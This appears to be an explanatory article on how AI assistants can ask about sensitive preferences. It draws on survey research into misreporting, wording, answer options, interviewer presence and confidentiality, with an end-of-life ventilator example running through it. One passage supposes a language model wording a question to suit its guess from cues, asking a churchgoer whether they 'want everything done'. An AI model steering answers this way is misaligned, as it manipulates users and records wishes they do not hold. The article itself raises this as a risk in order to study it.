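# How AI assistants should ask about sensitive personal preferences

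## What makes a question sensitive and how answers go wrong

A question is sensitive if people find it intrusive, risky to answer truthfully, or embarrassing when the true answer breaks a social norm. Pollsters and social scientists have worried about such questions since the first national sample surveys of the 1930s, because people distort their answers about drugs, sex, money and prejudice, which makes official statistics inaccurate. AI assistants now ask about the same subjects, but they ask one person at a time and usually act on the reply.

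Suppose a user asks an assistant to help write instructions for medical care at the end of life. Such instructions are part of advance care planning. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning*, a review of AI tools in this field, describes it as a voluntary discussion that makes a person's values and goals known in case that person later cannot speak. The user would refuse life-prolonging treatment such as a ventilator. Their family is religious and would want doctors to try everything, and the user does not want them to find out. The assistant needs to know the user's preference to draft the document.

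Families do divide this way. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* summarises research by Bulow and colleagues in which actively religious respondents requested more treatment and favoured prolonging life more than people who were only affiliated to a religion. Religious participants in the Belgian focus groups of *Preferences and challenges regarding medical decision-making among patients with a migration background* saw stopping life support as undesirable. However, some patients with a strong belief in fate seemed less intent on trying every treatment. An assistant that knew only the family's faith could therefore guess wrong about both the relatives and the user.

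### Three sources of sensitivity

*Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) gives the usual account of why a question is sensitive, which separates intrusiveness, threat of disclosure and social desirability. *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* (Krumpal, 2011) explains the distinction at more length. A question is intrusive when people in a culture consider its subject too private to raise, whatever the true answer is. Income, health and sexual preferences are common examples. Threat of disclosure is the worry that a truthful answer will reach someone outside the interview and lead to a lost job, a prosecution or trouble at home. Social desirability concerns answers that would break a norm. People deny what others around them disapprove of and claim what others admire.

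Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, distinguishes questions that everyone finds sensitive to be asked from questions that only some people find sensitive to answer. For example, a person who has never used marijuana reveals nothing sensitive by saying so.

The end-of-life question is sensitive on all three counts. Many people would find a question about their own death intrusive. This user also fears disclosure to the family, whose norm makes only one of the possible answers hard to give. A sibling who wanted every available treatment could say so in front of the family. A promise of confidentiality might ease the fear of disclosure, but it wouldn't make the question less intrusive.

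Researchers often gauge a question's sensitivity by counting how many people leave it unanswered, which they call item nonresponse. In Krumpal's figures from the German General Social Survey for 1990, 2000 and 2006, between 20.7% and 26.2% of respondents gave no household income, while at most 0.4% withheld their age. Only 0.4% to 0.7% failed to state a religious denomination, so most Germans were evidently comfortable telling an interviewer, though they might not have told their parents. Between 14.2% and 22.7% gave no voting intention, but this includes people who answered "don't know", so the total doesn't show how many were concealing a choice and how many had yet to make one.

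That ambiguity also affects the income figure, since some respondents may not know what the rest of their household earns. Researchers can also ask people directly how awkward a topic is. Coutts and Jann, whose study Krumpal reports, asked 2,075 members of a German online panel to judge several kinds of misconduct. They scored each kind by how many respondents thought it was wrong and how many thought most people would be uncomfortable admitting it. Shoplifting scored 79% and infidelity 73%, compared with 43% for marijuana use and 20% for keeping too much change.

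### Refusing, breaking off and misreporting

People who do not want to give a true answer can skip the question, abandon the conversation, or say something false. *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* (Brown, Heggeness and colleagues, 2019) considers how US households with noncitizen members might leave a citizenship question blank, enter a false status, or not return the form. Earlier randomized trials reviewed in the paper show that one unwelcome question can stop people from returning a form. In one trial, a request for a Social Security number lowered the mail response rate by 3.4 percentage points, and by 6.2 points in areas where response was already low.

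Carnes, Kolaja and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing individual and methodological risk factors for survey non-completion using machine learning*, examined breaking off, or quitting a survey partway, in a long-running health study of US military personnel. Of 58,609 new participants, 15.43% quit partway, compared with only 0.29% of the 80,986 people who had taken part before. New participants were somewhat more likely to quit in sections with more sensitive questions, as rated by two reviewers (a relative risk of 1.17). The position of a section mattered much more, and most of those who quit did so early. An abandoned questionnaire is therefore not always a sign of embarrassment, and the same caution applies to a user who closes the chat.

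Missing answers distort a survey when the people who withhold them differ from the people who reply. For an average, the distortion equals the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages. If a quarter of patients skip a question about life-prolonging treatment, and 60% of them would refuse the treatment compared with 40% of those who answer, the survey will show 40% when the true figure is 45%.

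Misreporting, or giving an untrue answer because the truth is sensitive, is harder to notice than a refusal because it leaves no visible gap. If the user in the example declines to answer, the draft has a blank that someone may fill later. If the user instead writes "do everything possible", the assistant produces a clear, well-formed document asking for the treatment the user wants to avoid.

Tourangeau and Yan conclude that misreporting on sensitive topics is common, depends largely on the situation, and is more or less motivated, in that respondents edit their answers to avoid embarrassment before an interviewer or repercussions from third parties. Researchers disagree about how conscious this editing is. Krumpal distinguishes impression management, where people try to control what others think of them, from self-deception, where they protect their own picture of themselves. Andersen and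 Mayerl, in a journal issue edited by Jann, Krumpal and Wolter (*Social Desirability Bias in Surveys*, 2019), looked for traces of both in how quickly people replied. Trainee teachers in Germany rated their own suitability for the profession on a tablet. They gave flattering answers faster when the trait in question was desirable and slower when it was undesirable. People may therefore claim a virtue almost automatically but need some thought to hide a fault. Response speed is only an indirect sign of what a person is thinking, though, and trainee teachers are a narrow group.

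### Why bias does not average out

Survey methodologists write a person's answer as the sum of a true value and two kinds of error. In Krumpal's notation, for respondent *i* on occasion *t*,

A<sub>it</sub> = T<sub>i</sub> + b + e<sub>it</sub>

Here A is the answer and T is the true value. *e* is random error, such as a slip of the finger, a misheard word or a bad day. It pushes answers up as often as down, so its expected value is zero and it shrinks towards zero in an average over many answers. *b* is bias, a tendency to err in one direction. Averaging more answers doesn't remove bias, so the average tends towards T + b.

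Surveying more people does not correct the error caused by untruthful answers. Suppose 40% of a population would refuse life-prolonging treatment, but one in four of these people tells the interviewer the opposite. If everyone else is truthful, the survey estimate will be about 30%. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 respondents reduces the margin of sampling error from about 3 points either way to about 1, but the estimate will still be about 10 points too low.

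The bias here is the share of people with something to hide multiplied by the share of them who hide it (0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10). A question can therefore be intensely sensitive for a few people without biasing the total much. With things people like to claim, there is more room for overstatement when fewer people have them. Sudman and Bradburn, whom Krumpal quotes, pointed out that there is more room to overstate library card ownership than voting, because most adults have no library card.

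Bias can also distort comparisons. If members of one religious group conceal a wish to refuse treatment and members of another do not, a survey will show a difference between the groups even if their wishes are identical. If both groups conceal it to the same degree, both figures will be too low, but the difference between them will be accurate.

An assistant with one user can't average answers across many people and can only ask the same person again. Asking again helps with typing errors and misunderstandings, but not when the user has a lasting reason to answer falsely. A user who fears that relatives will read the conversation may write "keep me alive" in March, April and May, and the consistency would make a false answer look like a firm preference.

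The equation also applies only if T exists. Some people have no settled preference about ventilators until somebody asks, so a better question would not reveal one they already held.

### Four conditions for a biased answer

Knowing that a topic is sensitive does not tell a researcher which way people will shade their answers, or whether they will do so at all. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, offer a more exact account. They object to the common label "social desirability bias" because it leaves open who desires the answer and why the respondent should care, and because fear of a fine or of violence is not a matter of social approval. On their theory, sensitivity biases an answer if and only if four things hold:

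1. The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning a person or organisation whose reaction matters. The referent can be the respondent.
2. The respondent believes that the referent can learn the answer, exactly or approximately.
3. The respondent has a belief about which answer, or which silence, the referent prefers.
4. The respondent expects a cost if the referent does not get it. The cost may be embarrassment, money or physical harm, and it may fall on someone else.

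All of the conditions concern what the respondent believes, so a user who wrongly thinks relatives can open the chat history will hold back as much as one whose relatives can. The table applies the theory to the end-of-life example.

| Referent | Can it learn the answer? | Answer the user thinks it prefers | Cost the user expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Yes, the user types it in | Often none, though the tone of earlier replies may suggest one | Embarrassment or a lecture, if the user reacts to the assistant as to a person |
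| The company that runs it | Possibly, through stored conversations | Usually none | Vague: a leak, or use of the data elsewhere |
| The family | Possibly, through a shared device, a saved conversation or the finished document | Accept treatment | Quarrels, pressure, estrangement |
| The user | Yes | Perhaps the answer a loyal or devout child would give | Guilt |

The family is the only outside referent that plausibly meets every condition, and the theory predicts that answers will then err towards accepting treatment. The company probably fails the third condition, since few users imagine that a software firm cares whether they want a ventilator. It still matters because, through it, the answer could reach people who do care. The theory covers people and organisations, and an assistant is neither, so experiments would have to show whether users treat it as an audience.

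Krumpal reviews a similar theory by Stocké, which multiplies three conditions together: a strong wish for approval, a perceived risk of disapproval because privacy is lacking, and a belief that the choice of answer will affect how others react. If any one of them is zero, people give their true answers. Stocké found the expected interaction in a survey on racial attitudes. Both theories are useful in practice because they imply that an interviewer need not remove every pressure on the respondent. An assistant can't change the family's religious convictions, but it may be able to influence the user's belief about who will see the conversation.

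Privacy is only a partial remedy. Bias that comes from guilt or self-image remains even when an answer is completely secret, because the person giving it still knows what it is. Medical instructions also work only if someone reads them, so the user in the example can hope to control who reads the document and when, but cannot keep it from everyone. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes electronic systems that let health professionals in different institutions store and exchange patients' end-of-life preferences so that a doctor can find them in time.

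The theory predicts the direction of the bias more readily than its size. Blair and colleagues suggest measuring respondents' beliefs directly, by asking who they think is listening and what those listeners want to hear, and they found in their review of past experiments that the bias is often small. The "if and only if" also needs care, because the self counts as a referent and an analyst can therefore nearly always name some audience after the fact. The theory is most informative when analysts write down the referents and the expected direction before seeing any answers.

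### How researchers check answers against the truth

Direct evidence of misreporting comes from validation studies, which compare answers with records or other known facts. Blair and colleagues cite two examples. In the US National Election Study of 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. In a meta-analysis of drug research, between 30% and 70% of people whose drug use was confirmed by clinical tests underreported it.

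Such comparisons need care. Part of the turnout gap could arise because voters are more willing than non-voters to take part in election surveys. Later researchers matched individual respondents to voter files and concluded that misreporting was a major cause. But some respondents may have answered falsely because they mistook an earlier election for the latest one, not because the question was sensitive.

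Brown and colleagues had the same problem when they compared citizenship answers with Social Security and tax records. A mismatch might mean concealment, ignorance about a housemate, or a record that belongs to somebody else. So they used the answer about the same person's age for comparison. Ignorance and bad record matching should cause problems with age too, so extra problems that appear only with citizenship, and mostly among noncitizens, point to sensitivity.

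Records of this kind are rare. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) cites a review of over 35 years of research on randomized response, a method that uses chance to disguise each person's answer. The review counted only six published studies that checked answers person by person, and Höglinger and Jann knew of five more since. Most researchers instead ask two random groups the same question in different ways and prefer whichever way yields more admissions. This is called the more-is-better assumption. They reason that people sometimes deny an embarrassing truth but hardly ever confess to an embarrassing falsehood, so the extra admissions must be honest. For things people like to boast of, such as voting, the assumption becomes less-is-better, and researchers prefer whichever way yields fewer claims.

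People do make false admissions, however, usually by accident. For example, if 200 of 1,000 people have shoplifted and 120 of them admit it when asked directly, the estimated rate is 12%. A more complicated method might persuade none of the other 80 to be honest, but confuse a tenth of the 800 innocent people into giving an answer that counts as an admission. The estimate would then rise to 20%, which is the true rate. Under the more-is-better assumption, the new method would look better, even though it made nobody more truthful and counted 80 innocent people as shoplifters.

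Researchers have found false positives in surveys on sensitive topics. In *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann (2021) asked people in Germany and Switzerland about conditions that almost nobody there has, such as Chagas disease, a tropical infection. One indirect method, the crosswise model, produced estimates as high as 15% where the true figure was practically zero. Höglinger and Jann had some of their participants roll an online die and win two dollars if they reported a six. The software recorded the rolls, so the researchers knew who had cheated before asking them about it, and could count false denials and false confessions separately.

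Preferences are harder to check than conduct. Records show whether someone voted, but not whether they privately want to refuse a ventilator. An advance directive doesn't settle the question, because the person may have written it with the same relatives in mind. The more-is-better assumption is also weak here, because it requires knowing which answer is embarrassing. Refusing treatment is the awkward answer in this user's family, but wanting it may be awkward in a family that regards long intensive care as pointless suffering. Höglinger and Jann note a similar problem with reported numbers of sexual partners, where the socially desirable answer may differ between men and women.

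### How an assistant learns what a user wants

Surveys ask people for their preferences. An AI assistant can ask too, but it can also arrive at a preference without asking. It can store something the user mentioned in an earlier conversation and recall it later. It can also infer a preference from what the user asks about. For example, a user who has asked about hospice care, and then about how to disagree with a devout mother, has given strong hints without stating a wish. Finally, its developers may have trained it on other people's choices before the user first opened the program, for instance by showing raters two replies, recording which one they preferred, and adjusting the system to produce more replies like it. Training or adjusting a system on choices, ratings or statements about what people want is called preference learning.

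Each route has its own errors. When an assistant asks a question, users may refuse to answer or misreport. A stored answer keeps any bias it had when the user gave it, and anyone who later gains access to the account becomes another person whose reaction the user may worry about. Inference avoids the problem of users editing their answers, but it can attribute to people a wish they do not have, much as a confusing survey method can record people as having done things they haven't. It can also reveal a wish they had chosen to keep private. In preference learning, a bias that many raters share can affect the replies that every later user receives.

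The person who supplies the preference may not be the patient. In *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot study in which nurses, helped by a chatbot, consult the relatives of nursing home residents about advance care planning. They chose relatives because older adults in Chinese culture commonly leave such decisions to their adult children, and because families' belief that aggressive treatment is beneficial remains a major barrier to planning. A resident who privately wanted less treatment would then depend on an account from relatives, the same people the user in the example is hiding from.

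## Wording, question order and answer options

The easiest way to get more truthful answers is to change the question. Survey researchers were already trying this by 1958, when Barton published a two-page humorous article about it. Krumpal describes the article as an overview of ways to ask embarrassing questions without embarrassing anyone, and Yan opens a talk on sensitive questions with it, under the heading "Did you kill your wife?" Textbooks still recommend such techniques. According to Krumpal, most of these recommendations come from survey practice, and experiments testing them have had mixed results.

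### Forgiving introductions

A forgiving introduction presents the sensitive answer as common, understandable or excusable before asking for it. One of Yan's examples, from a 1997 paper by Holtgraves and colleagues, is "Almost everyone has probably committed vandalism at one time or another." A respondent who hears this may expect less disapproval and feel less guilt, but the wording doesn't change who else might learn the answer.

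Yan lists 13 comparisons from the Holtgraves paper, each giving the ratio of admissions with the introduction to admissions without it. For academic cheating the ratio was above 1 in all three studies (1.31, 1.67 and 1.68), so the introduction seemed to help. For drink-driving it was 1.63 in one study but 0.90 and 0.72 in two others, and for illegal drug use it was 1.20 and 0.60. Both shoplifting ratios were below 1. Admissions were lower with the introduction in five of the 13 comparisons.

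Two larger online experiments also found no general benefit. Peter and Valkenburg (2011), in *The impact of "forgiving" introductions on the reporting of sensitive behavior*, asked 3,802 people aged 12 to 89 about their use of sexual media, with or without a forgiving introduction. The introduction made no difference overall. It increased reports among 12- to 25-year-olds who scored high on a measure of the tendency to give socially approved answers, but changed little for people over 25. This pattern is plausible, since young people who want approval have the most to gain from reassurance, but it comes from dividing the sample twice, and small subgroups are more likely than a whole sample to show differences by chance.

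Näher and Krumpal asked 1,176 people about voting, infidelity, drunk driving and antidepressants, in an experiment reviewed in *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025). Some respondents got a plain question, while others got forgiving wording or a context that made the behaviour seem more or less acceptable. The effects were inconsistent across the four topics. Respondents' beliefs about the social norm influenced their answers more strongly and consistently than the wording did, probably because one sentence from a stranger does little to change what people have learned about their neighbours' opinions.

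Some evidence does favour supportive or forgiving wording. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Catania and colleagues in which supportive wording led people to report more sexual behaviour that others might consider taboo. In *Minimizing social desirability bias in measuring sensitive topics*, Charles and Dattalo asked 220 mental health providers to rate 15 pairs of statements about the stigma that providers attach to their own clients. One statement in each pair used forgiving language and the other used traditional language. Social desirability significantly influenced answers to the traditional statements but not to the forgiving ones, and providers agreed more with the forgiving ones on average. However, the sample was not random, and the statements in a pair were similar rather than identical, so some forgiving statements may have expressed a milder opinion that more providers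 actually held.

Bursztyn and colleagues give two reasons why forgiving wording can backfire. It can signal that the topic is shameful, because ordinary questions don't come with excuses. In a 2015 study by Kaplan and Yu, forgiving descriptions made a topic seem more sensitive, especially to interviewers. It can also suggest an answer, because a person who hears that almost everyone has done something may infer that the researcher expects a yes, and say yes. Any resulting false admissions would count as a success under the more-is-better assumption. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore advise keeping the introduction under 25 words and leaving out moral adjectives such as "responsible".

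Some people may also skip the introduction online. *Questions on honest responding* (Vésteinsdóttir, Joinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that over a quarter of internet survey participants skip the instructions.

### Presupposing the behaviour

A question can also take the behaviour for granted, as in "How many times did you witness a crime?" A respondent who has never witnessed one must then correct the interviewer. This wording is meant to make it easier to admit the behaviour than to deny it. A gentler approach is to ask first whether someone has "ever, even once" taken something from a shop, and then ask about recent thefts, since an old lapse is less embarrassing than a current habit.

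Questions that presuppose a preference carry a stronger risk of suggestion. If an assistant asks, "Which treatments would you want to refuse?", a user with no objection to any treatment has to reject the premise, and a user who has never thought about it may name one or two to be cooperative. Someone asked about past conduct at least has a fact to rely on, while a user with an unsettled preference may have only the question's premise as guidance.

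### Familiar words and open questions

People may find it easier to discuss a subject in their own vocabulary. Blair and Sudman tested this in *How to Ask Questions About Drinking and Sex* (1976), using 1,172 personal interviews across the United States. In half of the interviews, the interviewer first asked respondents for their word for someone who had drunk too much, then used that word in the question. The other half used "intoxicated". Blair and Sudman also varied whether the question was open or came with a card of answers from "never" to "daily", and whether it had an introduction of at least 15 words. Combining these three variations gave eight versions of the questionnaire.

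For all three drinking questions, respondents reported more than twice as much drinking when the question was long, open and in their own words as when it was short, closed and in standard words. The open format and the extra length each accounted for part of the difference. Using respondents' own words had no statistically significant effect by itself, although Blair and Sudman still recommended it.

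They had no records for individual drinkers, but they compared the reported totals with US alcohol production. Even the highest reports covered only 65% of the beer and 62% of the liquor. People still seemed to be underreporting, which suggests that most of the extra drinking they reported was real. It is less clear that the length of the questions helped, because the long question about drunkenness also had a forgiving introduction, which said that people occasionally drink on an empty stomach or have a little too much.

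The gains appeared only in the amounts people reported. The share who said they had done something at all varied by less than seven percentage points between versions, with no consistent pattern. Blair and Sudman concluded that people first decide whether to admit a behaviour, and wording mostly affects how much they then report. The end-of-life question from the previous section is closer to a yes-or-no question than to a count of drinks, so this experiment gives little reason to expect that longer or more familiar wording would change the answer.

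### Ranges and what they suggest

Ranges are meant to make a number less revealing. A person who won't disclose an exact salary may be willing to choose a range. But respondents also infer from the ranges what the questioner considers normal, and they may take the middle of the list as typical and place themselves in relation to it.

Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, measured this effect among 339 adults aged 18 to 45 in and around Chicago. They asked people how many sexual partners they had had, using either an open question or one of two lists of options. The low list offered 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and "5 or more". The high list offered 0, 1–4, 5–9, 10–49, 50–99 and "100 or more". People who chose a range then gave an exact number.

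| Average partners reported | Low list | Open question | High list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past year | 1.43 | 1.65 | 3.38 |
| Past five years | 2.62 | 3.12 | 5.33 |
| Lifetime | 4.73 | 7.20 | 6.28 |

Respondents given the high list reported, on average, more than twice as many partners for the past year as those given the low list. The lifetime figures don't follow the same order, and their differences were only marginally significant. Tourangeau and Smith also mention a conflicting result from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. Its respondents reported an average of 3.1 partners over five years with an intermediate list and 2.3 with an open question, but the difference was not significant.

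None of these figures is known to be accurate. Men reported more partners than women, but in a closed population the totals for opposite-sex partners should match, so at least one sex was misreporting. Since some men may exaggerate and some women may leave partners out, the high list may have led people to answer more honestly, to exaggerate, or both.

The lists made less difference when an interviewer asked the questions than when people answered on a computer. An assistant's users also answer on a screen, so they may be especially open to such hints. If an assistant helping with debts offers "under $1,000", "$1,000 to $5,000" and "over $5,000", a user who owes $40,000 may conclude that their debt is unusually large. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, generally prefer open questions for amounts. If someone doesn't give a figure, they suggest asking "Was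 it more or less than X?" This recovers some missing answers, although the choice of X can also hint at what is typical.

### Answer options that save face

Changing the answer options has worked better than changing the introduction. *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures* (Daoust, Bélanger and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in 12 countries. Half of each national sample answered yes or no to questions such as whether they had hosted friends or family in the past week. The other half read a short forgiving introduction and could also answer "occasionally" or "only when necessary". The second format raised admissions in 47 of 48 comparisons, by an average of 9 percentage points for going without a mask and 16 for having people over.

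The format itself could explain part of this increase, because three of its four answers counted as an admission, compared with one of two in the plain version. Honest people who would have rounded a single lapse down to "no" may also choose "occasionally". Daoust and colleagues tested for this with a Canadian survey that also asked about permitted activities. The new format raised reports of prohibited behaviour by about 10 points and of permitted behaviour by about 3. If the format alone adds 3 points, reduced embarrassment would account for the other 7 or so. They had no outside record of what people had done.

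That experiment could not separate the effect of the introduction from that of the answer options. *No Introduction Necessary* (Zaal, 2025) separated them in an experiment with 1,151 people, a sample designed to represent the Dutch population. Each person received the introduction, the face-saving options, both or neither. The options reduced the measured bias by up to 23%, while the introduction had no overall effect and added nothing when combined with the options. Bursztyn and colleagues also cite a voting experiment by Belli and colleagues in which face-saving options made reported turnout modestly more accurate.

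This is probably because an answer option like "only when necessary" lets people admit the behaviour and justify it at once, whereas a forgiving introduction still leaves them to admit it with a bare yes.

### Order and explanation

Textbooks advise moving from general questions to specific ones and leaving sensitive subjects until the end. Early, easy questions are supposed to build rapport and make the sensitive ones seem like a natural next step. Blair and Sudman followed this advice, asking about gambling first and sex near the end so that fewer people would quit. Every respondent got the questions in the same order, so their experiment could not show whether that order helped.

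Before asking people about their sexual partners, Tourangeau and Smith had them rate either permissive or restrictive statements about sex. They expected the permissive statements to make women more willing to report many partners. Instead, people who rated the permissive statements reported fewer partners over the past five years, an average of 2.95 compared with 4.24 in the restrictive group. Only 58% of respondents agreed with the permissive statements, while 78% agreed with the restrictive ones, so some people may have reacted against a view more permissive than their own. The effect was not significant for the past year or for lifetime totals, and it depended on the respondent's sex and on how the interview took place. Even so, it is a reason to avoid introducing sensitive questions with liberal opinions.

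Explaining why a question is necessary is meant to make it less intrusive. *The effect of question preface on response rates to a telephone survey* (1994) describes an experiment with 400 adults in a midwestern US city. Some heard a general introduction to four questions about sex, and others heard one that referred to public concern about AIDS. Women who heard the AIDS version were more likely to answer the questions about partners in the past year and extramarital sex. But neither men nor women reported different amounts of sexual experience depending on which introduction they heard.

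An assistant can often give a better reason for asking than a survey can, because the answer affects what the assistant will do for the user. A promise of confidentiality is different because it concerns who can learn the answer.

### How clinicians raise sexual matters

Clinicians' position is closer to an assistant's, because they ask one known person and act on the reply. Some begin with a normalising statement ("Many people notice changes in their sex life after this operation"). Some ask permission first ("Would it be all right if I asked about that?"), which is meant to reduce intrusiveness by letting the patient decide whether to discuss the subject.

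The clinical literature recommends such phrases more readily than it tests them. *Female Sexual Health*, a set of proposals for better communication with patients, still calls on professional societies to develop phrases that help clinicians start these conversations. In *What Is Normal?*, a study based on their own accounts, practitioners describe telling patients who find some sexual activity unpleasant that they are not alone, and telling women that they may say no to sex. These patients had already raised the problem. The accounts show that clinicians value normalising as part of care, but not whether it makes patients more truthful.

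Normalising one answer can also make another harder to give. A doctor who says "Everyone has these urges" may put most patients at ease but discourage a patient who doesn't have them from saying so. *Asexuality Disclosure in Healthcare*, a small pilot survey, argues that asexual patients risk disbelief when clinicians treat sexual desire as universal. It recommends neutral prompts and an explicit "asexual" option on forms.

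Good phrasing may matter less than whether another person is present. In *Women's sexual health improvement*, a Polish study, one-sixth of participants told a gynaecologist face to face that they had no pain during sex, then reported pain in a later survey on a tablet. Being asked a second time may have contributed, but the tablet also spared them from telling someone directly.

### Four versions of the end-of-life question

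The user in the running example would refuse a ventilator, but their religious family would want them to have one. The table lists four ways an assistant might ask and the effect the experiments suggest each would have.

| Version | Wording | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "If illness left you unable to breathe on your own, would you want a ventilator?" (yes or no) | A user who fears the family's reaction leans towards "yes" |
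| Forgiving | "Many people would rather not be kept alive by machines. Would you want a ventilator?" (yes or no) | Little change for most adults, and some undecided users may follow the hint |
| Graded | "Would you want a ventilator for as long as it keeps you alive, for a limited time to see whether you improve, or not at all? You can also say you haven't decided." | More users move away from an unconditional "yes" |
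| Explained and open | "This document tells doctors what to do if you can't speak. What would matter most to you then?" (followed by a question about ventilators) | More users answer, but not necessarily more truthfully |

These are extrapolations from surveys about past behaviour to a question about a future wish. The forgiving version has the weakest support, because Peter and Valkenburg found little effect above age 25, and people planning for the end of life are mostly well over that age. It also excuses only one answer, so a user who privately wants every treatment would find it harder to say so if their family disapproves of long intensive care.

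The graded version has the best experimental support, but its middle answer creates a problem that surveys do not have. Daoust and colleagues could simply count "only when necessary" as an admission, whereas "for a limited time" in a medical document is an instruction that doctors may follow. A user who wants no ventilator may choose the middle answer because it is easier to defend to a devout mother, and could then spend days on one. The assistant would need to ask what "a limited time" means and whether the user would accept any time at all.

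The open version suits a user who hasn't yet thought about ventilators, since it starts with what they care about. But the experiments that favour open questions are mostly about amounts, and a general answer such as "I don't want to suffer" doesn't settle whether the user wants a ventilator. None of the four wordings changes what the family would think if they read the document.

### When every user gets a different wording

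A survey asks everyone the same question in the same words, while a language model can phrase it differently each time to match the user's vocabulary, age or mood. The changes in wording may help a user understand the question, but they make answers hard to compare.

In the earlier survey example, concealment lowered the reported share of people who would refuse treatment from 40% to 30%. Suppose an assistant asks one religious group a plain question that has this effect, and asks another group a gentler version that lets everyone answer truthfully. The groups will appear to differ by 10 points even if their wishes are the same, because only the first group's answers are biased. A developer who trained a system on these answers would teach it a difference created by the assistant's wording.

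Comparisons over time have the same problem. If a user chooses "not at all" in March and "for a limited time" in May, they may have changed their mind, or the assistant may have offered different options. Developers also can't test a question beforehand if the model composes it on the spot. Yan recommends pretesting forgiving introductions because their effects vary so much by topic.

Krumpal notes that human interviewers who feel uncomfortable with a question sometimes skip or reword it, which can seriously distort the answers. A language model may not be embarrassed, but it can phrase a question to suit the answer that cues in the conversation suggest. For instance, it might ask a user who has mentioned church whether they would "want everything done". That wording makes it harder for the user to say no, and a yes would then seem to confirm the model's guess.

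Blair and Sudman's interviewers kept the sentence fixed but let the respondent supply one word, and used the standard term if the suggestion was unsuitable. An assistant could similarly keep a few tested versions of a sensitive question, adapt only the vocabulary, and store the exact wording and answer options with each reply. If it chose between the versions at random, developers could find out which works best.

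## Who is asking and who can learn the answer

Better wording can make an answer less awkward to give, but it doesn't change who hears it. Survey researchers have had more consistent results from changing the audience, and the simplest way to do that is to remove the interviewer.

### Answering without an interviewer

In a self-administered survey, people read the questions on paper or a screen, or listen to a recording, and enter their answers themselves. In field experiments that Krumpal reviews, people who answered this way often reported more illegal drug use, alcohol problems, risky sex, abortions, depression and anxiety than people in ordinary interviews. Their answers about race also showed less social desirability bias.

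Many of these comparisons rest on the more-is-better assumption, so some of the extra admissions could be mistakes. Tourangeau and Smith's Chicago survey of sexual partners provides a stronger test, because men's and women's totals should match. When respondents answered without an interviewer, women reported more partners on average and men reported fewer, so the gap narrowed. It is more likely that both sexes became more accurate, with women omitting fewer partners and men adding fewer, than that only the women improved and the men got worse, as the more-is-better assumption implies. Both could still have been wrong, but carelessness alone would probably not move their answers in opposite directions.

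Respondents also adjust their answers to the person asking. In a 1946 experiment that Krumpal describes, people expressed fewer anti-Semitic opinions to interviewers who looked Jewish or had Jewish names. A 1988 study that checked people's claims to have voted against official records found that Black non-voters were more likely to falsely claim they had voted if the interviewer was also Black. So an interviewer who resembles the respondent doesn't guarantee honesty, perhaps because someone from the same community also seems to represent its expectations.

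When an interviewer has to be present, researchers sometimes put the sensitive questions on a separate sheet, which the respondent fills in and seals in an envelope. The interviewer never sees the answers, but some people still refuse to fill in the sheet, perhaps because they are worried about who will open the envelope.

Interviewers also encourage people to continue, so removing them can lead more people to quit. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which 24% of people broke off an automated telephone survey, compared with 2% when a human asked the questions. If the people with the most to hide are also the ones who hang up, a more private method could get franker answers from a less representative group.

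With no interviewer present, the choice between paper and computer matters less, but may still have some effect. Gnambs and Kaspar (2015), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, combined 460 comparisons covering more than 125,000 respondents. People admitted more on a computer than on paper, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive and they answered individually rather than in a group. But another meta-analysis, *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* (Dodou and de Winter, 2014), found practically no difference between the two on scales that measure how favourably people present themselves in general. Both results could be true if a screen makes it easier for people to admit a specific act but doesn't change how readily they claim everyday virtues.

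### Who else is in the room

Sometimes another listener matters more than the interviewer. Krumpal reports a meta-analysis by Tourangeau and Yan of nine non-experimental surveys that compared answers given with and without a parent or spouse present. Respondents gave markedly more socially approved answers when a parent was present, and this effect was consistent across studies. A spouse's presence had no significant effect. If anything, people admitted slightly less when the spouse was absent.

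A model by Aquilino helps explain the difference. In it, a bystander's effect depends on whether the question is about a fact or an opinion, whether the bystander already knows the answer, and whether the respondent expects trouble if the bystander finds out. A man whose wife has watched him smoke for 20 years gains nothing by denying it in front of her, and her presence may make his answer more accurate. A teenager whose parents don't know about their drug use has a good reason to lie. The researchers also did not decide who would be in the room, so couples who sat through an interview together may have fewer secrets than other couples.

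Teenagers who answer away from their parents may still be answering in front of friends. Adolescents report less drug use, drinking and sex when asked at home than when asked at school. Concealment at home may explain part of the gap, but Fendrich and Johnson, quoted by Krumpal, suggest that having friends nearby at school may also encourage exaggeration. The true figure could then lie between the two.

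In the end-of-life example, all three of Aquilino's factors predict a strong effect. The question is about a wish rather than a fact, the relatives don't know the answer, and the user expects a quarrel if they find out. An assistant that communicates by text usually can't tell whether someone is sitting next to the user. An assistant that speaks can add to the problem by reading the question about ventilators aloud in a shared kitchen, where others may hear it. Survey researchers could solve this by questioning every respondent in a private room, but an assistant can only ask whether this is a good moment or offer to continue in writing.

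### Confidentiality promises and casual websites

Researchers can also promise to keep answers confidential. Singer and colleagues reviewed experiments on such promises in 1995 and, according to Krumpal, found that they raised response rates, led people to skip fewer questions and made answers to sensitive questions more accurate, but that the average effect was small.

In three experiments from 1992, Singer and colleagues found that elaborate promises of confidentiality led more people to refuse than short promises or none at all. The promises may have backfired because the surveys were on harmless topics. People asked about drug use are probably already worried about who will see their answers, so a promise addresses an existing concern, but people asked about an ordinary subject may start to worry only after reading three paragraphs on data protection.

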